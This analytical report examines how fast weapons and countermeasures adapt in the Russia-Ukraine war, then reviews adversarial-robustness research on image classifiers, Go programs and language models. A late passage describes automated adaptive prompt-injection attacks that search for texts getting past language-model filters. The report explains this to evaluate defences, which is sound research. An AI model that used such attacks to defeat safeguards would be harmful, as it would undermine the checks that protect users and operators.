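Ukrainians noticed Russia's fibre-optic drones quickly. Beskrestnov, the electronic-warfare specialist, documented them on 7 March 2024, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews. The weakness was also easy to find, since soldiers can shoot at a drone they can't jam. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, the drones had to slow down to keep their cables from snagging on trees, and Ukrainian soldiers brought some down with shotguns. Yet Shutyi, the Ukrainian commander quoted earlier, remembered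 having essentially no counter the following winter, at least nine months after the first sighting.

Molloy writes that Ukraine copied the fibre-optic drone within a week, but copying a weapon is different from countering it, and the idea wasn't new to Ukraine. One manufacturer told Molloy that it had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022 but found the cable far too expensive, at $1,000 for 500 metres. Production of the fibre grew from nothing only in 2024 and 2025. The week is probably how long it took to build a working copy of a known design, and supplying an army takes much longer.

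Interceptor drones give a better idea of how long a complete answer can take. According to Molloy, a Ukrainian FPV drone first destroyed a fixed-wing drone in February 2024. Russia began adding evasion equipment to some of its drones late that year. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (September 2025) reported that Russia had recently started mass-producing Supercam drones with radio detectors, which sense an approaching interceptor and trigger an evasive manoeuvre. By these dates, the first answers took up to ten months, and mass production of drones with these detectors took about a year and a half. The starting date is uncertain, because a Ukrainian officer had already described FPV interceptors at a conference covered in Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023). Russia may also have had little reason to respond while interceptors were still rare.

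The weapon's developer has to follow similar steps to fix it. Someone has to notice that performance has fallen, find the cause, devise a fix and get it to the units. Noticing can be hard, because observers can't tell from a miss what caused it, and nobody saw where many of the later Excalibur shells landed. Finding the cause was easier for pilots of the Mavic quadcopter, whose drones all used a standard control frequency that jammers could target. Even so, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, the jamming went on for months before pilots received firmware that let them change frequencies.

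Ukraine struggles to spread technical answers across its forces. Three defence specialists writing for the Modern War Institute say that its engineers and soldiers often devise an answer in days or weeks. But the lessons spread largely through informal networks, and the armed forces lack a formal process for passing them on, so one brigade may have a good answer long before another hears of it. Official approval can add to the delay. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian volunteer group Dignitas, told The Strategist that a mobile drone-repair workshop took nine months to certify, even though the group had written the certification criteria itself.

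### Paint, software, radio parts and missiles

Paint is probably the fastest thing to change. A crew can repaint a truck with materials it already has, but someone has to paint every truck. Retraining a neural network takes longer, but the developer can then copy the result to any number of drones with almost no extra work. If stripes spread through the Russian truck fleet over several months, Ukrainian developers might have an update ready before most of the trucks were striped. Paint has the advantage when a unit needs to hide only a few vehicles for a few days.

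Software is easy to copy, but someone still has to load it onto the drones. Molloy reports that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025. At that rate, new versions can reach the front in replacement drones, already installed at the factory. The delay then depends on how many older drones each unit has in stock. A unit with six weeks' supply would keep flying the old version for six weeks unless it updated the drones itself.

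Both sides need new hardware when drones change radio frequency. In 2023 most FPV drones used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands. Molloy found that by 2025 they were using frequencies from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200. A drone maker who moves to a new band needs a different transmitter, receiver and antenna for each drone. Molloy says the defenders still don't have enough jammers to cover all these frequencies along the whole front.

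Larger weapons can also change quickly if they are built in batches. According to Molloy, Ukraine's long-range drones get major modifications every four to six weeks and smaller ones in between. Russia has repeatedly altered the Lancet attack drone. Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* (2026) describes a version called Izdeliye-51, which has a system for evading interceptor drones and a laser rangefinder that sets off the warhead at a distance, so that a protective net no longer stops it. The article doesn't say how long Russia took to make these changes after nets and interceptors came into use.

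Interceptor missiles take much longer to change or replace. Lockheed Martin delivered just over 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025 and aims to be able to make 2,000 a year by the end of 2030, according to Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). Ukraine is developing a cheaper interceptor with European partners. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII* reports that the manufacturer first tested it in June 2026 and that it won't be ready before 2027. Engineers can update a missile's software faster, but that doesn't help a battery that has run out of missiles.

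### What the reported intervals measure

The two most quoted figures, eight weeks and two months, come from one 2023 electronic-warfare conference that Breaking Defense covered. Other figures come from Molloy's interviews, the Strategist article, Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) and Samuel Bendett, an American drone expert quoted by the think tank CEPA.

| Reported interval | Who gives it | What it times |
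|---|---|---|
| About 8 weeks | Blythe Crawford, a British air commodore, in Breaking Defense | From one version of a system to the next |
| 2 months | Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer, in Breaking Defense | From the day he showed a drone until it was obsolete |
| 7 months in 2022, 4–6 weeks by early 2025 | The Strategist | How long new technology stayed in service before being replaced |
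| 2 weeks to 3 months | Bendett, in CEPA | Developing new drones and new defences against them |
| 4–6 weeks | Molloy | Major modifications to Ukrainian long-range drones |
| 3–6 months | Defense.info | How far Russian changes, including doctrine and training, lag behind Ukrainian innovations |
| A month or more in early 2023, 2–3 days by 2024–25 | Defense.info | A Russian counter to a Ukrainian innovation |

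Crawford and Kalinin gave almost the same length of time, but Crawford was describing how quickly a developer has to produce the next version, while Kalinin was predicting when a drone would stop being useful. A developer who waited the full eight weeks might leave units with a drone that had been losing effectiveness for most of that time.

The Strategist's series is the only one that covers several years, but the article gives no source for it. It puts the service life of new technology in 2023 at five or six months, two or three times the figure Kalinin gave at the end of that year. The two figures may refer to different equipment. Replacement is also a poor measure of defeat, because an army may replace a drone that still works with one that is cheaper or flies farther.

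The two Defense.info figures could both be right. A Russian unit might find a new jammer setting in three days, while the army takes months to change its training and organisation. But the article gives no example of a counter that took only two or three days. It also describes Russia as consistently one cycle behind, then says Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones.

Estimates like these probably make the cycle look shorter than it is, because people remember the weapons that an opponent defeated. Suppose an opponent counters four weapons after 2, 4, 6 and 8 weeks but still hasn't countered a fifth after 40. The average for the four defeated weapons is 5 weeks, but the average for all five is at least 12 and keeps rising until the opponent counters the fifth.

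### Retraining on battlefield video

To retrain a neural network to recognise a new disguise, developers usually start with labelled video of the disguise. After retraining, they have to check that the network still recognises everything it did before, and get the new version to the front.

Ukraine's main collection of labelled video for ground targets is Avengers Labs, the platform behind the 70% detection figure. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, it contains 5 million annotated frames. Most come from Delta, the battlefield-management software, whose detection system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, and staff keep adding new frames. At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames would be only about 46 hours of continuous video, but they would be far more useful if they came from many short clips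 than from a few flights.

Companies can license the data if they pass checks, including one that they have no ties to Russia. Britain will also get access under an agreement it signed on 24 August 2026, according to *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026).

A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on aerial targets. The ministry built it with other Ukrainian agencies and the American software company Palantir, and more than 100 Ukrainian companies have used it to train models. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes ordinary and thermal images of these targets, recorded in different weather and at different times of day. A company would look there for examples if its interceptor drone had trouble with the new jet-powered Shaheds, but it would need Avengers Labs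 for an attack drone that missed striped trucks.

Foreign companies have worked with Ukrainian war data since 2022, but mostly with older recordings. Resilience Media describes a move towards data that Ukraine updates almost in real time, which should shorten the wait for examples of a new disguise. The ministry hasn't said how long it takes to get from the first labelled picture of a new disguise to an updated network on a drone at the front, the interval that matters most to a Russian crew deciding whether to repaint.

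If a cover hides a truck from both the software and the people watching the video, nobody labels the truck, and the next version of the network will probably miss it too. A disguise that fools only the software is much easier to deal with, because people can still label the truck. Labeled examples may also be too few to have much effect. If the collection contained 5,000 frames of striped trucks, they would make up 0.1% of it, and the developer might have to give them extra weight in training.

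Encryption makes it harder for the opponent to learn from captured drones. According to Defense.info, both armies encrypt their software, while engineers can copy a hardware design in weeks. Someone who recovers a drone can see which camera and antenna it uses, but can't easily read an encrypted neural network or optimise a pattern to fool it. Encryption probably only delays this, because the drone must decrypt the network to run it. It also doesn't stop a jamming crew from measuring a drone's radio frequencies, or a truck crew from trying a new paint scheme.

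No public record shows how well a fielded neural network performed as opponents adapted to it. The ministry has given the 70% figure more than once in 2026 but never published a series of figures over time. Such a series would still be hard to interpret, because retraining raises the figure while Russian adaptation lowers it. To separate these effects, the ministry would have to keep an old version of the network, run it on new video every month, and have people find the vehicles without the software.

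The number of strikes isn't a good substitute. Kulakova reports in *Ukraine's FPV Drones Slash Russian Lancet Attacks, Reducing Strikes by 90%* that strikes by Russia's Lancets, some of which use onboard recognition, fell by 90%. They fell because Ukrainian interceptors were shooting down the reconnaissance drones that find targets for the Lancets, so the Lancets' own software may have been working as well as ever.

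### How much faster upgrades could help

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much the time between upgrades matters. Suppose a weapon works 70% of the time when it is new. Countermeasures push this down towards a floor of 6%, and the part above the floor halves every two weeks. Performance after t weeks is then:

performance = 6 + 64 × 2^(−t/2)

It starts at 70% and falls to 38% after two weeks, 22% after four and 10% after eight. An upgrade then restores it to 70%, and the decline starts again.

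To get the average, let S be the starting performance, F the floor, h the halving time and T the time between upgrades. The average is the area under the curve from 0 to T, divided by T. The area under 2^(−t/h) is (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h)), where ln 2 is about 0.693, so:

average = F + (S − F) × h / (T × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

Upgrading every eight weeks gives an average of 6 + 64 × 0.338, or about 28%. Upgrading every two weeks gives 6 + 64 × 0.721, or about 52%. Upgrading weekly raises the average only to 60%, so each further halving of the interval requires twice as many upgrades and raises the average by less.

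The halving time is invented, and the other two numbers only roughly match those reported for Excalibur. The model's assumptions matter at least as much as its numbers, and the table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Change to the model | Average with upgrades every 8 weeks | Average with upgrades every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 52% |
| The opponent needs 4 weeks to respond to each upgrade | 55% | 70% |
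| Each upgrade restores only half of the lost performance | 17% | 37% |
| A unit receives each upgrade 2 weeks after other units | 17% | 29% |
| Performance halves every week instead of every two | 17% | 41% |

In the model, performance starts to fall on the first day, but an opponent normally needs time to notice the new version and find its weakness. If that takes four weeks, a developer who upgrades every two weeks always stays ahead, as long as each upgrade forces the opponent to start again. Moving a drone to a new frequency may do that, but slightly better software may leave the same weakness.

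Late delivery can cancel almost all of the benefit of frequent upgrades. If the opponent starts to adapt when the first units use a new version, a unit that gets it two weeks later has a weapon the opponent has already half adapted to. With upgrades every two weeks, that unit averages 29%, barely more than the 28% it would average with on-time upgrades every eight weeks. This suggests Ukraine might gain as much from spreading fixes more evenly as from devising them faster.

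The benefit depends on the ratio of T to h, so an opponent who adapts twice as fast cancels the effect of upgrading twice as often. The model also gives every week equal weight, but units tend to stop using a weapon once it stops working. A hit rate calculated from shots fired could therefore exceed the model's average, even though the weapon was useless for most of the period.

### Interception rates that fall and recover

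Real performance records are much less regular than this curve. Ukraine's interception rate for long-range Russian drones is one of the longest series, though it covers a whole defence of guns, missiles, jammers and interceptor drones, only some of which use machine vision. Re: Russia (2025) reports a rate of 94–97% from August 2024 to February 2025 and 82% in May 2025. By October it was 80%, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X*. It recovered to 90% in March 2026 and 91.5% in May, then fell again in July, partly because of jet-powered drones.

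Recovery time runs from when performance falls below a stated level until a fix restores it. If that level is 90%, recovery here took most of a year, far longer than the weeks that officers quote for individual drones. Welsch credits the recovery to better coordination and new interceptor drones, which Ukraine had to build in large numbers and train crews to fly.

The cause of the first fall is less clear. Yasir Atalan, a CSIS analyst quoted in Euromaidan Press' *FT*, attributed it to Russia's larger swarms and higher-flying drones, and said that Ukraine's defences hadn't got worse. Results also vary so much between attacks that a few nights can change a monthly figure. By Anokhin's count, 66% of the drones got through on 9 August 2025.

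### What the Iskander figures can show

Launch and interception figures for Russia's Iskander-M ballistic missile illustrate how hard it is to infer a countermeasure's effect from combat records. Patriot, the only system in Ukrainian service that can stop the missile, tracks it by radar, so the figures don't measure a neural network's performance. In October 2025, press reports suggested that Russia had upgraded the missile's software so that it could manoeuvre more effectively just before impact. RUSI's *Iskander* examined the claim using a count of launches and interceptions that includes the KN-23, a similar North Korean missile.

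| Period in 2025 | Missiles launched | Missiles intercepted | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to the start of summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1–24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

(RUSI rounds the first and last shares down, to 15% and 17%.) The rate had been just as low earlier in the year, so the last two rows alone don't show that Russia halved Patriot's effectiveness within weeks. The high summer rate may be what needs explaining.

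The averages also don't show how much results varied between attacks. Ukraine tended to intercept either all of the missiles in an attack or none of them. Over the summer it intercepted none in 36 of 50 attacks, while six attacks accounted for 52 of its 67 interceptions. It shot down all 8 missiles in one of those six attacks and 17 of 27 in another. Without those two attacks, the summer rate would have been 29% instead of 37%.

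This clustering makes the fall less certain than it would be if each missile were an independent trial. In that case, if the true rate hadn't changed, a gap as large as the one between summer and October would occur by chance about one time in 500. But missiles in the same attack meet the same defences, so counting each attack as one trial is more accurate. If there were 20 attacks in October, a number chosen for illustration, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

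Russia could also have lowered the interception rate by choosing different targets. Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries, so many missiles were aimed at places that none of them covered. Suppose Patriot stops 74% of missiles fired at places it protects and none elsewhere. If half of all missiles are aimed at protected places, the overall rate is 37%. If that share falls to 23%, the rate falls to 17% with no change to the missile or to Patriot. RUSI found that Russia had recently aimed more Iskanders at military training sites around Sumy, Poltava and Kropyvnytskyi. But it also found a longer-term decline in the interception rate in places with a known Patriot launcher, such as Kyiv and Odesa, so the choice of targets is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

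If the missile did change, Russia may have been firing it on a higher, steeper path. The missile would then arrive faster, which would leave defenders less time and let it turn more sharply, because the sideways force from the air grows with the square of speed. It would also lose range, which fits the move to nearer targets. The main problem with this explanation is that PAC-3, the more capable Patriot interceptor, has hit test targets much faster than an Iskander. But Ukraine also uses an older type, which sharp turns might affect more.

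Better decoys are another possible explanation. The Iskander can release six, and RUSI thinks improved decoys fit the reports of a software upgrade better than a steeper path does, since most missiles can already fly several kinds of path. RUSI had no direct evidence for this in 2025. In June 2026, Welsch relayed Ukrainian reports of decoys and radar reflectors that imitated the missile's signature more accurately, which makes this explanation somewhat more likely.

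RUSI was less convinced that Russia had simply overwhelmed the defences by firing many weapons at once. Russia had used large combined attacks since the start of the war, and Ukraine seemed to do better against Iskanders when more arrived together, possibly because Russia fires its largest salvos at cities like Kyiv, which have Patriots.

The supply of interceptors may explain more of the variation in interception rates than any change to the missile. The rate for ballistic missiles was 44% in August 2025, which Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol VIII* attributed partly to Western deliveries. It dropped to about 15% in October and recovered to about 30% in November. It reached nearly 40% in January 2026, and Welsch suggests in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIII* that a delivery of PAC-3 interceptors may have been the reason. In April it fell to 17%, which the Konrad Adenauer Foundation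 links to shortages after the war with Iran used up large numbers of interceptors. It rose to 26% in May, and Ukraine's defence ministry put the June figure at 40%.

An upgraded missile can't easily explain these recoveries unless Patriot's operators kept finding ways to counter it. They may have, since Patriot software updates wouldn't necessarily become public. But the reports of improved decoys came out in the same month that the interception rate returned to 40%, so if the decoys were already in wide use, they didn't prevent that recovery.

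The interception rate fell again in the autumn. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports 26 interceptions from September to November, about 8% of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles. The Ukrainian air force publishes only the interceptions, so the 8% depends on an outside group's estimate of launches. President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot interceptors a month, or 36 over three months. Even if all 36 had hit, they could have stopped only about 11% of the missiles, unless crews also had older stock. The 8% is therefore very weak evidence of how well Patriot works against the current Iskander.

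The most useful missing figure is how many interceptors Ukraine fired at each missile. If crews fired and missed more often than before, Russia had probably improved the missile or its decoys, and Patriot's developers would need to respond. If crews didn't fire, the missile was out of range or the battery had run out of interceptors, and a software update wouldn't have helped.

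## What fixed test sets measure and what adaptive attacks reveal

Combat records mix the effect of a countermeasure with changes in targets, supplies and tactics. Developers can avoid this by testing a system under controlled conditions, usually with a fixed test set, a collection of examples chosen beforehand that doesn't change in response to the system. An adaptive opponent, by contrast, observes a system and chooses actions to defeat it. Researchers have spent about a decade measuring how much difference adaptive opponents make for image classifiers, language models and programs that play the board game Go. These systems aren't weapons, but like much recognition software, they use neural networks.

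### Three ways to count errors

Suppose a developer has n labelled pictures, x₁ to xₙ, that played no part in training. Let wrong(x) be 1 if the system gets picture x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then:

average error = (1/n) × Σᵢ wrong(xᵢ)

The developer can also apply m known changes, t₁ to tₘ, to every picture. These might include fog, blur and a published adversarial patch.

fixed-attack error = (1/(n × m)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wrong(tⱼ(xᵢ))

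Worst-case error requires a threat model, which is a statement of what an opponent wants, knows, can do and can afford. If A is the set of all changes that the threat model allows, then:

worst-case error = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over t in A of wrong(t(xᵢ))

When measuring worst-case error, a picture counts as an error if even one allowed change defeats the system. Developers can rarely compute this number, because there are far too many allowed changes to try. A test finds only some of the changes that work, so its result is a minimum, and the true worst-case error may be much higher.

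A system can rank first on one of these measures and last on another. Suppose an army paints all its trucks in one style, either plain green, stripes, swirls or checks. The developer's list contains stripes and swirls, because crews have used them before. The table shows how many of 100 trucks each of three hypothetical detectors misses.

| Detector | Plain green | Stripes | Swirls | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
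| A | 5 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 95 |
| C | 20 | 24 | 26 | 35 |

Detector A has the lowest average error, 5%, but the highest fixed-attack error, 45%. Detector B has the lowest fixed-attack error, 13%, perhaps because its developer trained it on stripes and swirls. But an army that tries a check pattern can hide 95 of its 100 trucks from B. Detector C is the worst on plain trucks but has the lowest worst-case error, 35%. The best choice depends on how likely the opponent is to discover the check pattern.

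The formula for worst-case error assumes the opponent can pick a different change for every image, but a truck crew has to settle on one pattern before it knows where the drone will come from. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, such a pattern hid far fewer vehicles than patterns made for single images. A threat model should therefore specify what the opponent knows when choosing a change.

### Why a defence can pass old attacks and fail a new one

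To attack a neural network, researchers usually compute its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel of a picture slightly so as to increase the network's error the most. They make that change, recompute the gradient and repeat, often hundreds of times. The altered picture is therefore tailored to that network. If the developer retrains the network on such pictures, those changes may stop working. Other changes may still work, but finding them requires a new search against the retrained network.

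An attack can also fail because the search stops working. Suppose the developer adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change might still cause the same error. The developer's test shows high accuracy, although the network is no better at recognising anything.

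Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how common this was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed that all nine protected a classifier even from an attacker with full access to it. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

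Their methods were fairly simple. For a step like rounding, they ran the picture through the real defence but computed the gradient as if the step weren't there. For a defence that altered each picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. Under these attacks, six of the seven defences classified between 0 and 9% of pictures correctly, and the seventh 55%. (Some of the defences also came with extra training, which these figures leave out.)

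Adversarial training held up better. The developer searches for the most harmful change to each training picture and trains the network on the changed pictures to lower its worst-case error directly. One network trained this way still got 47% of pictures right under attack.

Athalye and colleagues also list simple checks that reveal a broken attack. An attacker who can change a picture without limit should always succeed, for example by replacing the tank with a sheep. If a test report shows a detector surviving unlimited changes, the attack failed for some technical reason, and the report's other results are weak evidence of robustness. The same is true if random changes cause errors that a gradient search missed.

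These findings changed how researchers tested their defences, but not enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose inventors tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got around all thirteen of the recent defences they picked. For most of them, accuracy under attack fell to that of a network with no defence. The researchers chose the thirteen to cover a variety of ideas, not at random, but they didn't drop any that proved hard to break.

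Many of the inventors had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Others had given the search a poor goal, so even a perfect search could have ended with a picture that the network still classified correctly. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers, though no single attack would have beaten every defence. A supplier's claim to have "tested against adaptive attacks" therefore means little without a description of how hard the testers tried.

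### Attack ensembles and unreliable benchmarks

One remedy is to run several different attacks and count the defence as failing on a picture if any of them succeeds. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, does this with AutoAttack, a series of four attacks. This is much better than letting the inventors of a defence choose their own attacks, but the list is still fixed, and RobustBench uses only one limit on how much an attack can change a picture. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, the usual limit lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%.

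Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that a single size can mislead. They measure a whole curve instead:

ρ(ε) = the share of pictures for which the smallest successful change is larger than ε

One network can be better than another against small changes but worse against larger ones. When the researchers varied the limit on the total change to a picture, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. When they varied the limit on the change to each colour value, all ten defences they tested on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, moved at least two places.

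AutoAttack's four attacks did fairly well in this study. The researchers scored every attack by how close it came to the best result from their whole pool, with 100% as the maximum. On 13 defences set aside for the comparison, AutoAttack scored between 98.3 and 99.7% under the limit on each colour value, and their own best combination scored between 99.1 and 99.9%. The choice of a single size therefore looks like the more serious flaw. But a score of 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better, so it doesn't rule out a stronger attack that nobody has invented yet.

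An attack's strength can also depend on the software used to run it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks. One well-known attack scored 90.9% on a similar scale when run from one software library and 26% when run from another. A developer who used the second library could report in good faith that a weak network had survived a strong attack.

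A defence can work as well against new attacks of a familiar kind as against the one it was trained on, yet do much worse against another kind. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check a classifier's answers and reject deliberately altered pictures. They trained it on one attack, which could change each colour value by at most 8 steps. On CIFAR-10, that attack and two others under the same limit, which were not used in training, each got past the checker 57% of the time. An attack with a limit on the total change instead got past it 96% of the time.

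The size of the limits may explain part of that gap. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 in all. If every value changes by 8/255, the total change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7. The other attack had a limit of 3.0, so it could change the picture more. On STL-10, where full-size pictures have nine times as many pixels, the same calculation gives 5.2. There the attack limited to 3.0 did worse than the others, at 38% against 51%. A claim of robustness is therefore unclear unless it states which changes the opponent may make and how large they can be.

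Research on privacy provides a real case of the ranking problem in the invented table. A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct recognisable faces from a network trained on photographs of them. Inventors of defences usually test them with a published attack at its published settings. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed only the goal of the attack's search and the size of its steps. On one set of faces, attacks then succeeded 1.16 to 6.59 times as often. Before the change, 10.5% of reconstructions were recognisable under a defence called NegLS and 15.1% under another called TL-DMI, so NegLS looked better. After the change, NegLS was much worse, at 69.2% against 45.9%. Attack success tended to rise most against the defences with the best reported results, which suggests that some inventors had unintentionally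 tuned their defences to the test.

Language models show the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers could defeat most of the published defences they examined, including some that had done very well in their inventors' own tests. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. It searches for effective attack texts against each defence instead of using a fixed list, so if a developer trains a filter on the results of one search, the next search looks for texts that get past that filter. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Researchers have since automated a good part of the work, at least for text, but a failed automatic search still doesn't prove that a defence is sound.

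The defences that did best against *AutoDojo* restrict where the model may take its inputs from when it acts, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Fibre-optic drones similarly avoid jamming by doing without a radio link.

*PIPETTE* (2026) separates two meanings of "adaptive" in this research. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, while an iterative-adaptive attacker learns by trying repeatedly and observing the results. Both are realistic opponents in war, so a test that covers only one of them is incomplete. Engineers who extracted the network from a captured drone would be defence-adaptive. Truck crews who tried different paint schemes and noticed which trucks survived would be iterative-adaptive, and they would need no access to the software.

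No general solution to adversarial examples is in sight for image classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that adversarial training still withstands attack in practice. However, it is difficult to use with large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and doesn't protect against kinds of change that were absent from training. Some other methods are mathematically guaranteed to work, but typically only against changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

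### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. It should also be unusually hard to trick, because an opponent can only place a stone or pass, KataGo trained by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines.

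Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run the copy on any position but couldn't read its internal settings. The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early and lose on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

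The researchers then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule against early passing and ran the same attack again. The new adversary let KataGo's stones form a large ring, surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At that setting, the adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched version and, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, 97.3% against the unpatched one. Even at 10 million visits, KataGo lost 72% of the time.

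Both adversaries lose to human amateurs and beat KataGo only by steering it into positions that it misjudges. KataGo's results against strong players, which correspond to a low average error, did not reveal this weakness. Human experts have since learned to capture the ring without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer began to include ring positions in its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the program beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, and a later version never lost to it. Both versions would have passed a test against known attacks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the later versions. They also tried two defences of their own. One alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds, and the other was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different design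 of neural network. The table shows how new attacks did against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI.

| Defence | New attack | Program's search (visits) | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing (2022) | Ring capture | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | Retuned ring capture | 4,096 | 47% |
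| The same, December 2023 | Retuned ring capture | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | Retuned ring capture | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Final round's attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Newly trained attack | 512 | 81% |
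| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Newly trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retuned ring capture | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues also report that retuning raised the original attack's win rate against a defended network from 0 to 92%, presumably with less search than the 4,096 visits in the table. The retuning took 8% of the computing power used for the defence. To a human, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings, but not that rings in general can be captured. The "gift" attack was a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't legally take one back.

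The defences did help. After nine rounds, a newly trained attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original attack had won nearly all of its games against an undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and that a program trained on enough different attacks might eventually be safe. If the same is true of targeting software, a developer who quickly obtains examples of each new disguise could keep up with modest resources. The software would still miss some targets whenever a new disguise appeared, because the examples come from disguises that have already worked.

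Two reports from 2026 suggest that the best humans can again beat Go programs, but only one concerns the ring trick or anything like it. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The account of the second game describes careful ordinary play, so it isn't evidence about adversarial attacks.

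The other report is more relevant. In August Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost all three of his games against an earlier program in 2017, said in a livestream that he could now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) relays his claim that this can work even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. His claim fits the research well, but he didn't specify a program version or a number of games.

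### What tests with small changes leave out in war

Most of the image research limits an attacker to changes that a person would barely notice, usually at most 8 steps out of 255 per pixel. That limit is sensible for studying neural networks, but an army has no reason to obey it. A white stripe on a dark green truck can change a pixel by 150 steps, nearly twenty times the limit. A network could therefore have the best score on RobustBench and still miss a truck under a tarpaulin.

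In other ways these tests make the opponent too strong. They usually give the attacker the network itself and exact control over every pixel, while a truck crew has neither. The measured error could therefore be higher or lower than the error in combat.

An opponent can also exploit a detector's weaknesses without altering the target. Suppose a detector finds 90% of trucks in daylight and 40% at dusk, and nine-tenths of the test pictures show daylight. The detection rate on the test is 85%. If the opponent learns about the weakness and drives only at dusk, the rate falls to 40%. Choosing roads with tree cover, or weather that the developer never filmed, can lower the rate in the same way.

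Fixed test sets also leave out decoys. A standard test of this sort checks whether the system correctly labels a picture of one object. It doesn't include scenes with forty decoys beside ten tanks, and it doesn't penalize the system for wasting a missile. The opponent chooses the ratio of decoys to targets, so any ratio in a fixed test set is only a guess.

Testing one sensor at a time can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a drone marks a truck when either its normal camera or its thermal camera recognises it, that each camera finds 90% of untreated trucks, and that their errors are independent. Paint lowers the normal camera's rate to 20%, and a heat-blocking cover lowers the thermal camera's to 30%. The drone would still mark 92% of trucks with only the paint and 93% with only the cover, but just 44% of trucks with both.

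| Treatment | Normal camera | Thermal camera | Either camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint only | 20% | 90% | 92% |
| Cover only | 90% | 30% | 93% |
| Both | 20% | 30% | 44% |

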